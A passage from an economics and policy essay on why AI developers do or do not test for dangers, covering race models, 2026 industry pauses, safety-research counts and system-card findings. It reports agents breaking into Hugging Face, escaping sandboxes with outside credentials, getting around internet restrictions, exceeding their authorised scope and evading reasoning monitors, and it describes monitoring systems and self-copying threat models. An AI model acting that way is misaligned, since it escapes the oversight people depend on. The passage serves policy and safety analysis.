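An unwelcome test result can harm an AI developer's business. It may show that a model has crossed a threshold at which the company promised safeguards, or delay a release while rivals go ahead. Some laws may require the company to report the result, and it may later be used against the company in court. Good and bad results are also unequal in the way Lyndon described, because one clear case of an agent breaking out of its test environment is hard to explain away, while fifty trials of good behavior don't rule out later misbehavior.

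On the other hand, a bad test result does less damage to an AI developer than to a chemical company, as long as the developer knows how to correct the fault. A company may have to abandon a chemical that causes cancer, but if an agent reads passwords it shouldn't, its developer may spend a few weeks retraining it and then sell the corrected version.

People harmed by AI agents would probably find it easier to prove their case than people harmed by chemicals, because the damage usually appears sooner than a cancer does and computers keep logs. For example, people know whose agents broke into Hugging Face. But the developer holds much of the evidence, and some harms would be very hard to trace, such as a disaster that began when an older agent wrote a weak safety test for a newer one.

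Whether a company can safely remain ignorant also depends on how it writes its own rules. If safeguards apply only once a test has shown that a model is dangerous, a company can avoid them by testing badly. If they apply unless the company can rule the danger out, it faces the same safeguards when it doesn't know as when it finds danger, so a test can only help it. Wagner wanted the courts to reverse the burden of proof in the same way.

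The comparison with chemicals is weakest in its assumption that a company can choose not to know. A chemical company can make and sell a solvent for thirty years without finding out whether it causes cancer, because making the solvent doesn't require testing its toxicity. An AI developer measures what its models can do as part of building them. It wants to know how well an agent writes code, and an agent that is very good at finding bugs in software is likely to be good at exploiting them. The developer's own staff also use the agent every day. Strategic ignorance about capabilities is therefore difficult to maintain.

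Staying ignorant about an agent's propensities is much easier. A firm can sell an agent without finding out whether it would collude with a competitor's agents, or whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think that no one is watching. Those answers come only from tests that someone decides to build. Some questions about distant threats can't be answered yet because the relevant agents don't exist, and it would be unfair to call a company strategically ignorant for leaving those questions open.

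Polinsky and Shavell's model, like Tsoy's, depends on customers bearing the harm. If third parties bear it instead, the test has no value to the firm under either disclosure rule. If the firm must also disclose the result, even a small penalty for bad news gives the test negative value.

A government could avoid the problem by deciding which tests companies must run. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to do this perfectly should also make companies publish the results. But they doubt that regulators know enough to choose the right tests. They cite US bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Regulators who require tests of AI models, under laws examined in a later section, face the same difficulty with agents that nobody has yet built.

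### Two results that OpenAI could have done without

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the strongest evidence against strategic ignorance in AI. In August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began rolling out two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

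In August OpenAI acted because it couldn't exclude the danger, without waiting for proof. A company bent on ignorance would not have done this, and OpenAI behaved as a company does when ignorance gives it no protection. Hacking ability is an unusual risk, however, because it can also attract customers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also presented the model as the state of the art in cybersecurity, so the finding that obliged the company to restrict Astra's functions also gave some customers a reason to want them. OpenAI could hardly have built such a model without noticing how good it was.

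The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger counterexample. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI tested for this tendency even though finding that an agent exceeds its orders has no marketing value.

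But customers would soon have found some of this themselves. An agent that strays outside its instructions will eventually do something a customer complains about, such as deleting the wrong files. When a model is weeks from release, its developer will hear about the fault from either its own testers or its customers, and hearing it from testers nearly always does the company less harm. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, a second incident would also have hurt OpenAI more than a company with a clean record. And acting on the problem did OpenAI only limited harm, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November.

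Both cases involve the same company, the same autumn, and models that were finished or nearly finished. They are good evidence that a developer will sometimes test for a dangerous tendency and accept the consequences of the result. They are much weaker evidence of how often developers decide against testing, because a test that was never run has no result to report.

A developer has less reason to test for distant threats but also less to fear from the results, and these differences partly cancel out. Customers are not about to discover the fault, so the developer lacks the best reason it had to test GPT-6.1. But a test showing that agents two generations from now might collude would not delay a release and probably would not cross a threshold, and there are no victims yet who could sue. The main drawback for the company is a document proving that it knew, which matters only if the danger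 arrives and the company has done nothing about it. So when developers fail to test for distant threats, ordinary neglect is probably a more common reason than strategic ignorance. Strategic ignorance is more plausible for the few tests whose results could call a company's whole line of research into question, because releasing a corrected version a month later would not solve that problem.

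## How competition affects the time and money given to testing

Testing takes time as well as money. If a developer has no rivals, delaying a release for testing mainly delays its income, but if it has a close rival, it may lose some customers for good.

Suppose the $20 million test delays an agent by three weeks, and the agent's future profits are worth $2 billion today. At a discount rate of 20%, receiving those profits three weeks late costs the developer about $21 million. If 2% of the business also moves permanently to a rival in each week of the delay, the developer loses another $120 million. The test then costs the developer $161 million in all, which is more than the $116 million the test would be worth to the developer even if it had to pay for all the harm.

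A race is therefore a different problem from the externality, because the developer would skip the test even if it had to pay for all the harm. Most of the $120 million isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains roughly what the developer loses.

### Two firms deciding whether to wait

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI product that may be unsafe and chooses whether to release it immediately or test it first. A firm that releases immediately learns during the first period whether its product is safe, because an unsafe product causes a disaster. After a disaster, the firm pays damages and withdraws the product, which ends the harm. A firm that waits spends the first period testing. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe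 one. Testing is free, but a rival that releases a safe product in the meantime keeps more than half the market.

For example, with invented figures, let the market be worth $100 million a period and let each product have a 50% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe product costs $120 million in damages, which cover all the harm, and firms that release together split both the market and the damages. The test is perfect, a firm that goes first keeps 80% of the market, and the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is then:

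| | Rival tests first | Rival releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $25 million | $10 million |
| Firm releases immediately | $30 million | $20 million |

A firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release without testing, even though they pay the full cost of any harm. Each earns $20 million, but would have earned $25 million if both had tested.

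Firms have less reason to race if their products are less alike. If one product's safety reveals nothing about the other's, a firm that tests has a fair chance of getting the market to itself later, because the rival's product may fail. Each firm then does best by matching the rival's choice to test or release, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If, in addition, going first secured only 60% of the market instead of 80%, both firms would test.

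When tests are poor, however, similar products can make firms delay release. A firm can then learn more from watching customers use its rival's product than from its own test, so each would prefer the other to release first. Choi and colleagues find that as the danger rises, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long, and eventually neither firm wants to release early. In the version of their model where damages equal one period's profit, this happens once the chance that a product is unsafe reaches about 73%. Larger damages should lower that threshold.

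The model describes faulty products better than distant catastrophes, because a developer can't withdraw an agent that has copied itself to other people's servers. It also omits the choice of how much to spend on safety.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

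Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, as summarized by the public policy school where two of the economists work (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. For example, suppose that winning is worth $100 billion if there is no disaster, and that a disaster costs the owners of every firm $200 billion. The chance of disaster is 30% if four equal firms race and 28% if one of them drops out. A firm expects to lose $42.5 billion if it stays in and $56 billion if it leaves, so it stays in, even though all four would be better off if nobody raced.

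Extra resources always speed up the race in this model. They also make the race more dangerous in markets above the critical size, but they make it safer in smaller markets, because firms there put enough of the extra resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race less safe in a market with few firms.

In both models, firms competing for a large first-mover prize can choose less safety than they would choose together, even when they understand the danger. A rule that binds all of them can then raise their profits. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in the race may be acting in their own interest. Competition can also make firms too slow, but only in Choi and colleagues' model, because firms in that model learn from one another's releases.

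### Separating the race from the externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each problem contributes when three companies are racing. It starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are assumptions, and the results only show how the two problems interact.

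If arriving early no longer improved a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If the prize stayed but each company counted all the danger from its own research, instead of a third of it, the risk would fall to 33%. A shared rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. The race for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference between 75% and 6% if Gan removes it first, but 39% if he first removes the externality, which is the danger that companies don't count. Because each of these two forces makes the other worse, there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them, even in a model built to separate them.

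Gan also models a requirement that every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by competing harder, raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. A rule that requires more spending on tests but doesn't restrict release dates could lose some of its benefit in the same way.

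### When competition does not lower safety

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should increase spending on preventing many types of accident, because safety work is often hard to separate from improving the product. For example, Tsoy's travel agencies used safer chatbots to win bookings from one another.

Economists disagree about whether greater danger slows the race when a catastrophe would harm every competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it doesn't, because the risk of ruin appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that it can. In their model of two firms, when the danger is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop as long as the other also stops. If each can see immediately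 that the other has stopped, they avoid racing forever.

A firm's incentive to stop seems to depend mainly on whether stopping changes what its rival does. A firm that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway gains little safety by stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, the race can continue forever if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, or if they strongly suspect that the rival will never stop. Faster detection can make things worse at middling levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

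Outsiders cannot easily see how a developer uses its internal models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. For example, a developer that holds back an agent for three months of testing might use it during those months to build the next one, while its rivals would see only that the agent was not yet on sale.

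### How long testing lasts

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of stories about companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The best-known stories are about OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. By April 2025, according to the newspaper's sources, some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model.

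OpenAI staff squeezed the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the May 2024 launch date that the company's leaders had set, according to the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The race models predict this decline, since OpenAI had far fewer close rivals while it was testing GPT-4 than it had two years later. But the accounts come largely from unnamed people at or around one company, and OpenAI also knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from its successors. OpenAI attributed part of the reduction to automated tests, which can do more in a day than people can. The decline hasn't been steady either. In 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have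 reached the company's "Critical" cybersecurity level. So the record supports the claim that launch dates sometimes limit testing, but it can't show how much of the change competition caused.

A short testing period is especially damaging when the agent being tested is highly autonomous. Testers can run a hundred copies of an agent at once, but seeing how it behaves after a week alone still takes a week. If they find a fault and the engineers fix it, checking the fix takes another week. A developer that allows seven days for testing can therefore look for such faults once, but has no time to check whether a fix worked.

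### The pauses of 2026

Before that summer's incidents, leaders of AI companies had favoured a common slowdown. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

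Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, took effect on February 24 and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

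One defence of this change is that if one company pauses, a less careful one may simply take the lead. Models differ on how rivals would react. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three equal companies slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without winning it. With four companies, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is worth less, the rivals speed up.

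But the condition also means that the promise doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when a company is under the most pressure to shorten its tests. A company far ahead of its competitors can pause without falling behind, even if it has promised nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer. On August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organizations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on August 31 in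 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents earlier that summer in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

All of these halts came after something had visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's August restrictions on internal work with Astra and its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to being exceptions, because both followed findings about the models themselves. But both also came after the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done if the break-in hadn't happened.

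Calls for a slower pace also grew after the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports a statement published on July 28 and signed by Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but it didn't ask any company to slow down yet. In September, Amodei argued for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. However, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, since Meta had delayed a model by itself.

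The record fits the models fairly well. Executives said they would slow down if others did, Anthropic weakened its promise to slow down alone, and the companies stopped work when incidents gave them more reason to. But two companies gave up some training time without an agreement, which is more than a simple race model would predict. The pauses were short, though, and because Anthropic and OpenAI both had incidents that summer, neither had to stop while its main rival had none.

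### Testing together

Developers could reduce the pressure to race by testing together or by agreeing on a minimum standard. If the developer and four rivals split the cost of the $20 million test equally, each would pay $4 million for a test worth $5.8 million to it. Sharing the cost doesn't remove the temptation to release early. In the table above, each firm would gain if both agreed to test, but would gain another $5 million by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

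*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI companies could cooperate, from testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, to pausing development when a model crosses an agreed threshold. They could also report incidents to one another, pool computing power for safety work and set technical standards. Some of this cooperation already takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has published few details.

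An agreement between rivals to delay their products is open to objection under antitrust law, which protects competition, because the rivals may be running a cartel. They might use safety as an excuse to restrict supply or keep out newcomers, and meetings about tests could become meetings about prices. Economic theory partly supports this worry. Gan, like Choi and colleagues, compares competition with the outcome that maximises the firms' joint payoff, which is also a cartel's goal. In Choi and colleagues' model, that outcome is best for society only if liability is set correctly, because otherwise the firms give harm the wrong weight relative to their customers' benefits. If the danger is small, an agreed delay could do more to protect the firms' profits than to protect people from harm.

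Felstead replies that governments can say which kinds of cooperation they allow. He notes that legal uncertainty may deter companies from cooperating even if their fears are mistaken. Anthropic asked US regulators for such guidance in 2024. US agencies published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing.

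This reply is strongest for sharing test methods and reports of failures, which companies can do without discussing prices or release dates. It is weaker for an agreed pause, because the purpose of that agreement is to delay products. A government could avoid much of the problem by setting a minimum testing period, so that companies wouldn't have to negotiate one with their rivals.

Shared standards could also lead every company to miss the same faults. Felstead expects joint testing to expose faults that one company would miss, and it probably would if each team used its own methods. But if all the companies ran the same approved tests and made the same repairs, their agents might become more alike, which makes a race more likely in Choi and colleagues' model. It would be safer to set a common minimum standard and let each company look for other faults in its own way.

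## What AI developers have studied and tested so far

If developers follow their incentives, they will test mostly for faults that customers notice or whose repair improves the product. They will do much less about faults that would appear only in more capable agents and would mainly hurt strangers.

If developers regularly paid to test for dangers that no customer could face yet, before any incident had drawn attention to them, that would be the clearest evidence against the claim that developers neglect dangers because they are distant. Tests of the agents a company runs on its own computers are weaker counterevidence, because the company would bear part of the harm. Distance would also be a poor explanation if developers neglected present dangers just as badly. A small share of testing effort is weak evidence of neglect by itself, since it may be the right share for a danger that nobody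 yet knows how to test for.

### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, when agents were still of little practical use. It covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, drawn from the companies' websites and from preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. It counts each paper once, under the approach that fitted it best. The last column below gives the researchers' forecast of how the companies' interest would change. A misaligned model is one inclined to act in ways its developer doesn't want.

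| Approach | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% | no large fall |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% | no large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | no large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | no large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | some growth |
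| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% | continued neglect |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | some growth |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% | continued neglect |
| Safety among many agents | 0 | 0% | continued neglect |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | some growth |

Delaney and colleagues asked whether research on each approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback helps with all three, because it stops chatbots from insulting people and makes them better at working out what a user wants. Research on power-seeking could make a product worse, because an agent that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and persist, and a model trained not to gather resources may be less good at the job.

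When several companies' agents cause a failure together, it is hard to know whom to blame, so no single company's reputation suffers much. Companies have the least incentive to deliberately build examples of misalignment. A company that trains a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it for negligence, as the chemical manufacturers Wagner describes did when they ran tests.

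The research areas most relevant to the dangers of autonomous agents are power-seeking, deliberately built misalignment, groups of agents and the control of untrusted models. Only four of the 80 papers dealt with any of these. This low count fits the prediction, but agents in those years could hardly carry out a long plan, so there was little power-seeking to measure. Some of the nine papers on safety evaluations may also be relevant to autonomy, since Delaney and colleagues include in that category tests of whether a model can copy itself to a new server.

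The 19 papers on interpretability don't fit the prediction well, since customers barely notice such work and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps with recruiting, or that it reflects the values and history of Anthropic, which published most of the papers. They left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis of incentives because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between approaches.

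The zero for multi-agent safety is probably the least reliable number in the table. DeepMind had already worked on Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well agents cooperate, and had a team working on game theory and groups of agents. The count left out this work for reasons such as a paper's first author being employed elsewhere or its title lacking the right keywords.

### The neglected areas since 2024

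The forecast of continued neglect looks wrong for research on deliberately misaligned models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, cites Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from models in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its models. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue with it against its commercial interest. But such research has some commercial value because it helps a company argue that its products are safe.

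Developers have made some progress in studying groups of agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, including how the model engages with messages from outside agents. Such communication is only a small part of the problem. The ten thousand shopping agents that empty a supplier's stock every night can do so without exchanging a message, so a test for messages would miss them.

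Governments and nonprofits have paid for some of the work on new designs. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was backing one approach with £59 million. That approach aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit. But nonprofits can be as impatient as companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of another approach, had moved away from it by 2024 because it doubted that results would arrive in time.

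Delaney and colleagues expected companies to adopt control if outsiders showed that it worked, and they have. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes monitoring of internal use and classifiers that block some actions. The incentives changed once developers became the heaviest users of their own agents. Such systems benefit a company immediately by letting it use agents it doesn't fully trust, so their growth doesn't count against the prediction.

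### Who ran the tests that developers cite

System cards are a better guide than research papers to what a company checks before selling a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. It found 519 evaluations, about seven per card, and 68% of them were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding.

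The mapping shows that the public case for a model's safety depends mainly on tests by the company selling it, and that outside tests aren't always financially independent of that company. It can't show that the internal tests are worse. A developer's own staff know the model best, and some dangers of internal use are hard for outsiders to assess because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, they often need direct access to the developer's systems. A funding link also can't prove that a funder influenced a result. The mapping counts an afternoon's benchmark and a month of careful probing equally, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose.

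Developers also neglect some dangers that AI already poses. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 outside sources, and drew on interviews with developers. It covered bias, fairness, privacy, environmental impact and effects on labor. The developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact.

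None of these harms depends on future agents, so delay can't explain why they are neglected. Like more distant threats, they often fall on people other than the customer. When a company uses a biased chatbot to screen job applicants, for example, the bias hurts the applicants rather than the company that bought the chatbot. Some harms, such as a leak of private data, can hurt the customer directly. Still, the pattern is a reason to think that the externality discourages testing at least as much as the delay does.

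### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2026

Both companies had serious incidents in the summer of 2026 and released new flagship models that November. The incidents may have led them to test more, so their system cards are a poor guide to what other developers do.

Pistillo and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people temporarily or permanently no longer control an AI system and its effects. The closest thing a company can test today is whether an agent exceeds its authority when doing so would help it finish a task. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),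 the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI built a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for straying outside its scope, so one model's perfect score was evidently a poor guide to how the next model in the same line would behave.

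thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both companies also found more signs that their newest models recognise when they are being tested, which makes good scores harder to interpret.

An agent that uses a stray password to leave its sandbox has taken one step towards copying itself, but it would still have to find its own files, move them to another machine and start running there. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes outside tests that measure steps like these separately and combine the success rates. This is cheaper and safer than letting an agent try the whole sequence, but the combined rate can be wrong if the steps aren't independent. An agent that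 succeeds at each of five independent steps 80% of the time would complete all five about a third of the time. In practice the steps may not be independent, because an agent that can recover from one mistake can probably recover from others.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, said that model was far from replacing the company's researchers. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later and decided that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

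thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that METR's estimate left the company no basis for confidence about this. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a range that runs up to 3 can't exclude 2. In Anthropic's favor, METR's figure referred to a different internal model, called Model 4, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The companies' thresholds differ, so their ratings don't show whose model is more capable.

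### Which version, and how early

METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is the right choice for a distant threat, because it gives a better idea of what is coming. But Anthropic already had Model 4 when the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, so even a thorough card would have left out a model the company was using in its own research.

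Anthropic's *Risk Report* addresses this problem more directly, covering some unreleased models and describing a review before internal deployment. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use when the misalignment is known to the company or appears only in certain situations. If that is correct, a test just before release comes after most of the danger has begun. The company's cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 describe "pre-deployment evaluations", but the phrase doesn't make clear whether staff were already using the models.

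OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior before expanding its internal use in Codex, the company's coding tool, according to Infobae, so some staff must already have been using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the same order, with containment in sandboxes during research and alignment tests at internal deployment. Testing at internal deployment is earlier than testing just before a sale, but it was not early enough in September, when an agent still in training got around its internet restrictions.

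Two developers have done better than the simple prediction, because they test for dangers that few customers could have noticed. Most of those tests, however, concern dangers that the companies had already encountered or were exposed to internally. OpenAI wrote its test of scope after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August *Risk Report*, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The work on deliberately built misalignment is the best exception, since it concerns faults that the companies hope never to see in a product.

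### How much effort this takes

Publications can make a company's effort look smaller than it is. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep research on robustness private because publishing it would help attackers. A company may also hold back safety work that would help rivals build better products, and some researchers don't bother to write up their work. Publications can also make a company's effort look larger than it is. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers choose which results to feature in system cards and have used mildly frightening findings about capabilities to their own advantage. If so, the cards may exaggerate the testing that makes a model look powerful and give less space to duller tests of whether it behaves well.

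Money, staff and computing power would be better measures, but the count of papers and the mapping of evaluations don't cover them. The 5% of computing power for safety in Gan's model of the race is an assumption. Even a published promise may not show what resources a company provides. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The promise also covered control research in general, so keeping it would not have shown how much of the computing power went to tests.

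Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of these, which is at most about 0.0001% of all transcripts. OpenAI's monitors escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs for review.

These percentages overstate the neglect, because most runs are routine and the monitors are supposed to pick out the suspicious ones. The absolute number is more informative. The company has about 30,000 agents working at any one time, and if each transcript took two hours to read carefully, reading 50 would keep two or three people busy for a week. Monitoring is separate from testing, and a company could spend very little on one and a great deal on the other. But reading what agents actually did helps people decide what to test for, because it is one of the few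 ways to find faults that nobody had thought of.

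## Promises and laws that require testing in advance

A developer that expects little profit from a test may run it anyway because it has promised to, or because a law requires it. How much such a promise or law achieves depends on which event starts the duty to test. Suppose a developer finishes training an agent at the start of January, gives it to its own researchers straight away and sells it in July. A duty that begins at sale allows six months of internal use without a test, while one that begins with training or internal deployment covers those months as well.

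Suppose the developer never sells the agent, but leaves it to do AI research unattended from January 4 to February 21, 2027, then replaces it with a better one. The agent could not harm any customers, but it might copy itself to a stranger's server or write a weak safety test for its successor. Several rules that seem strict would require nothing of this developer.

### Sale, internal use or training

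Early AI policy focused on the weeks before a release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the US and UK government testing institutes at that time assessed models only before outside release and could not track the agents that companies used in their own research. The paper recommends evaluating those agents continuously, with tests much like those already run before a release.

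Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments decide in advance which AI systems are too risky to build, and demand guarantees before development starts. It warns that even if a developer judges a model too dangerous to sell, thieves can steal it or staff can release it by accident. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, spread well beyond its intended users. Further training can also strip the safeguards from a stolen model for as little as $200.

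The argument is convincing about theft, but a developer can't test an agent that doesn't exist yet. Before training, the developer can only extrapolate from earlier models, so a duty to test at that stage amounts to a duty to plan, or to a ban. A ban could also stop researchers from deliberately training misaligned models to check whether their tests work. Internal deployment is a better trigger for most tests, because the agent exists by then and has had little chance to do damage. But OpenAI's September incident involved an agent still in training, so an agent that trains with real tools probably needs at least a short test before it gets them.

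### Promises with a threshold

In a voluntary policy, a developer names a threshold, says how it will test whether a model has reached it, and promises certain safeguards if it has. By April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had published such policies.

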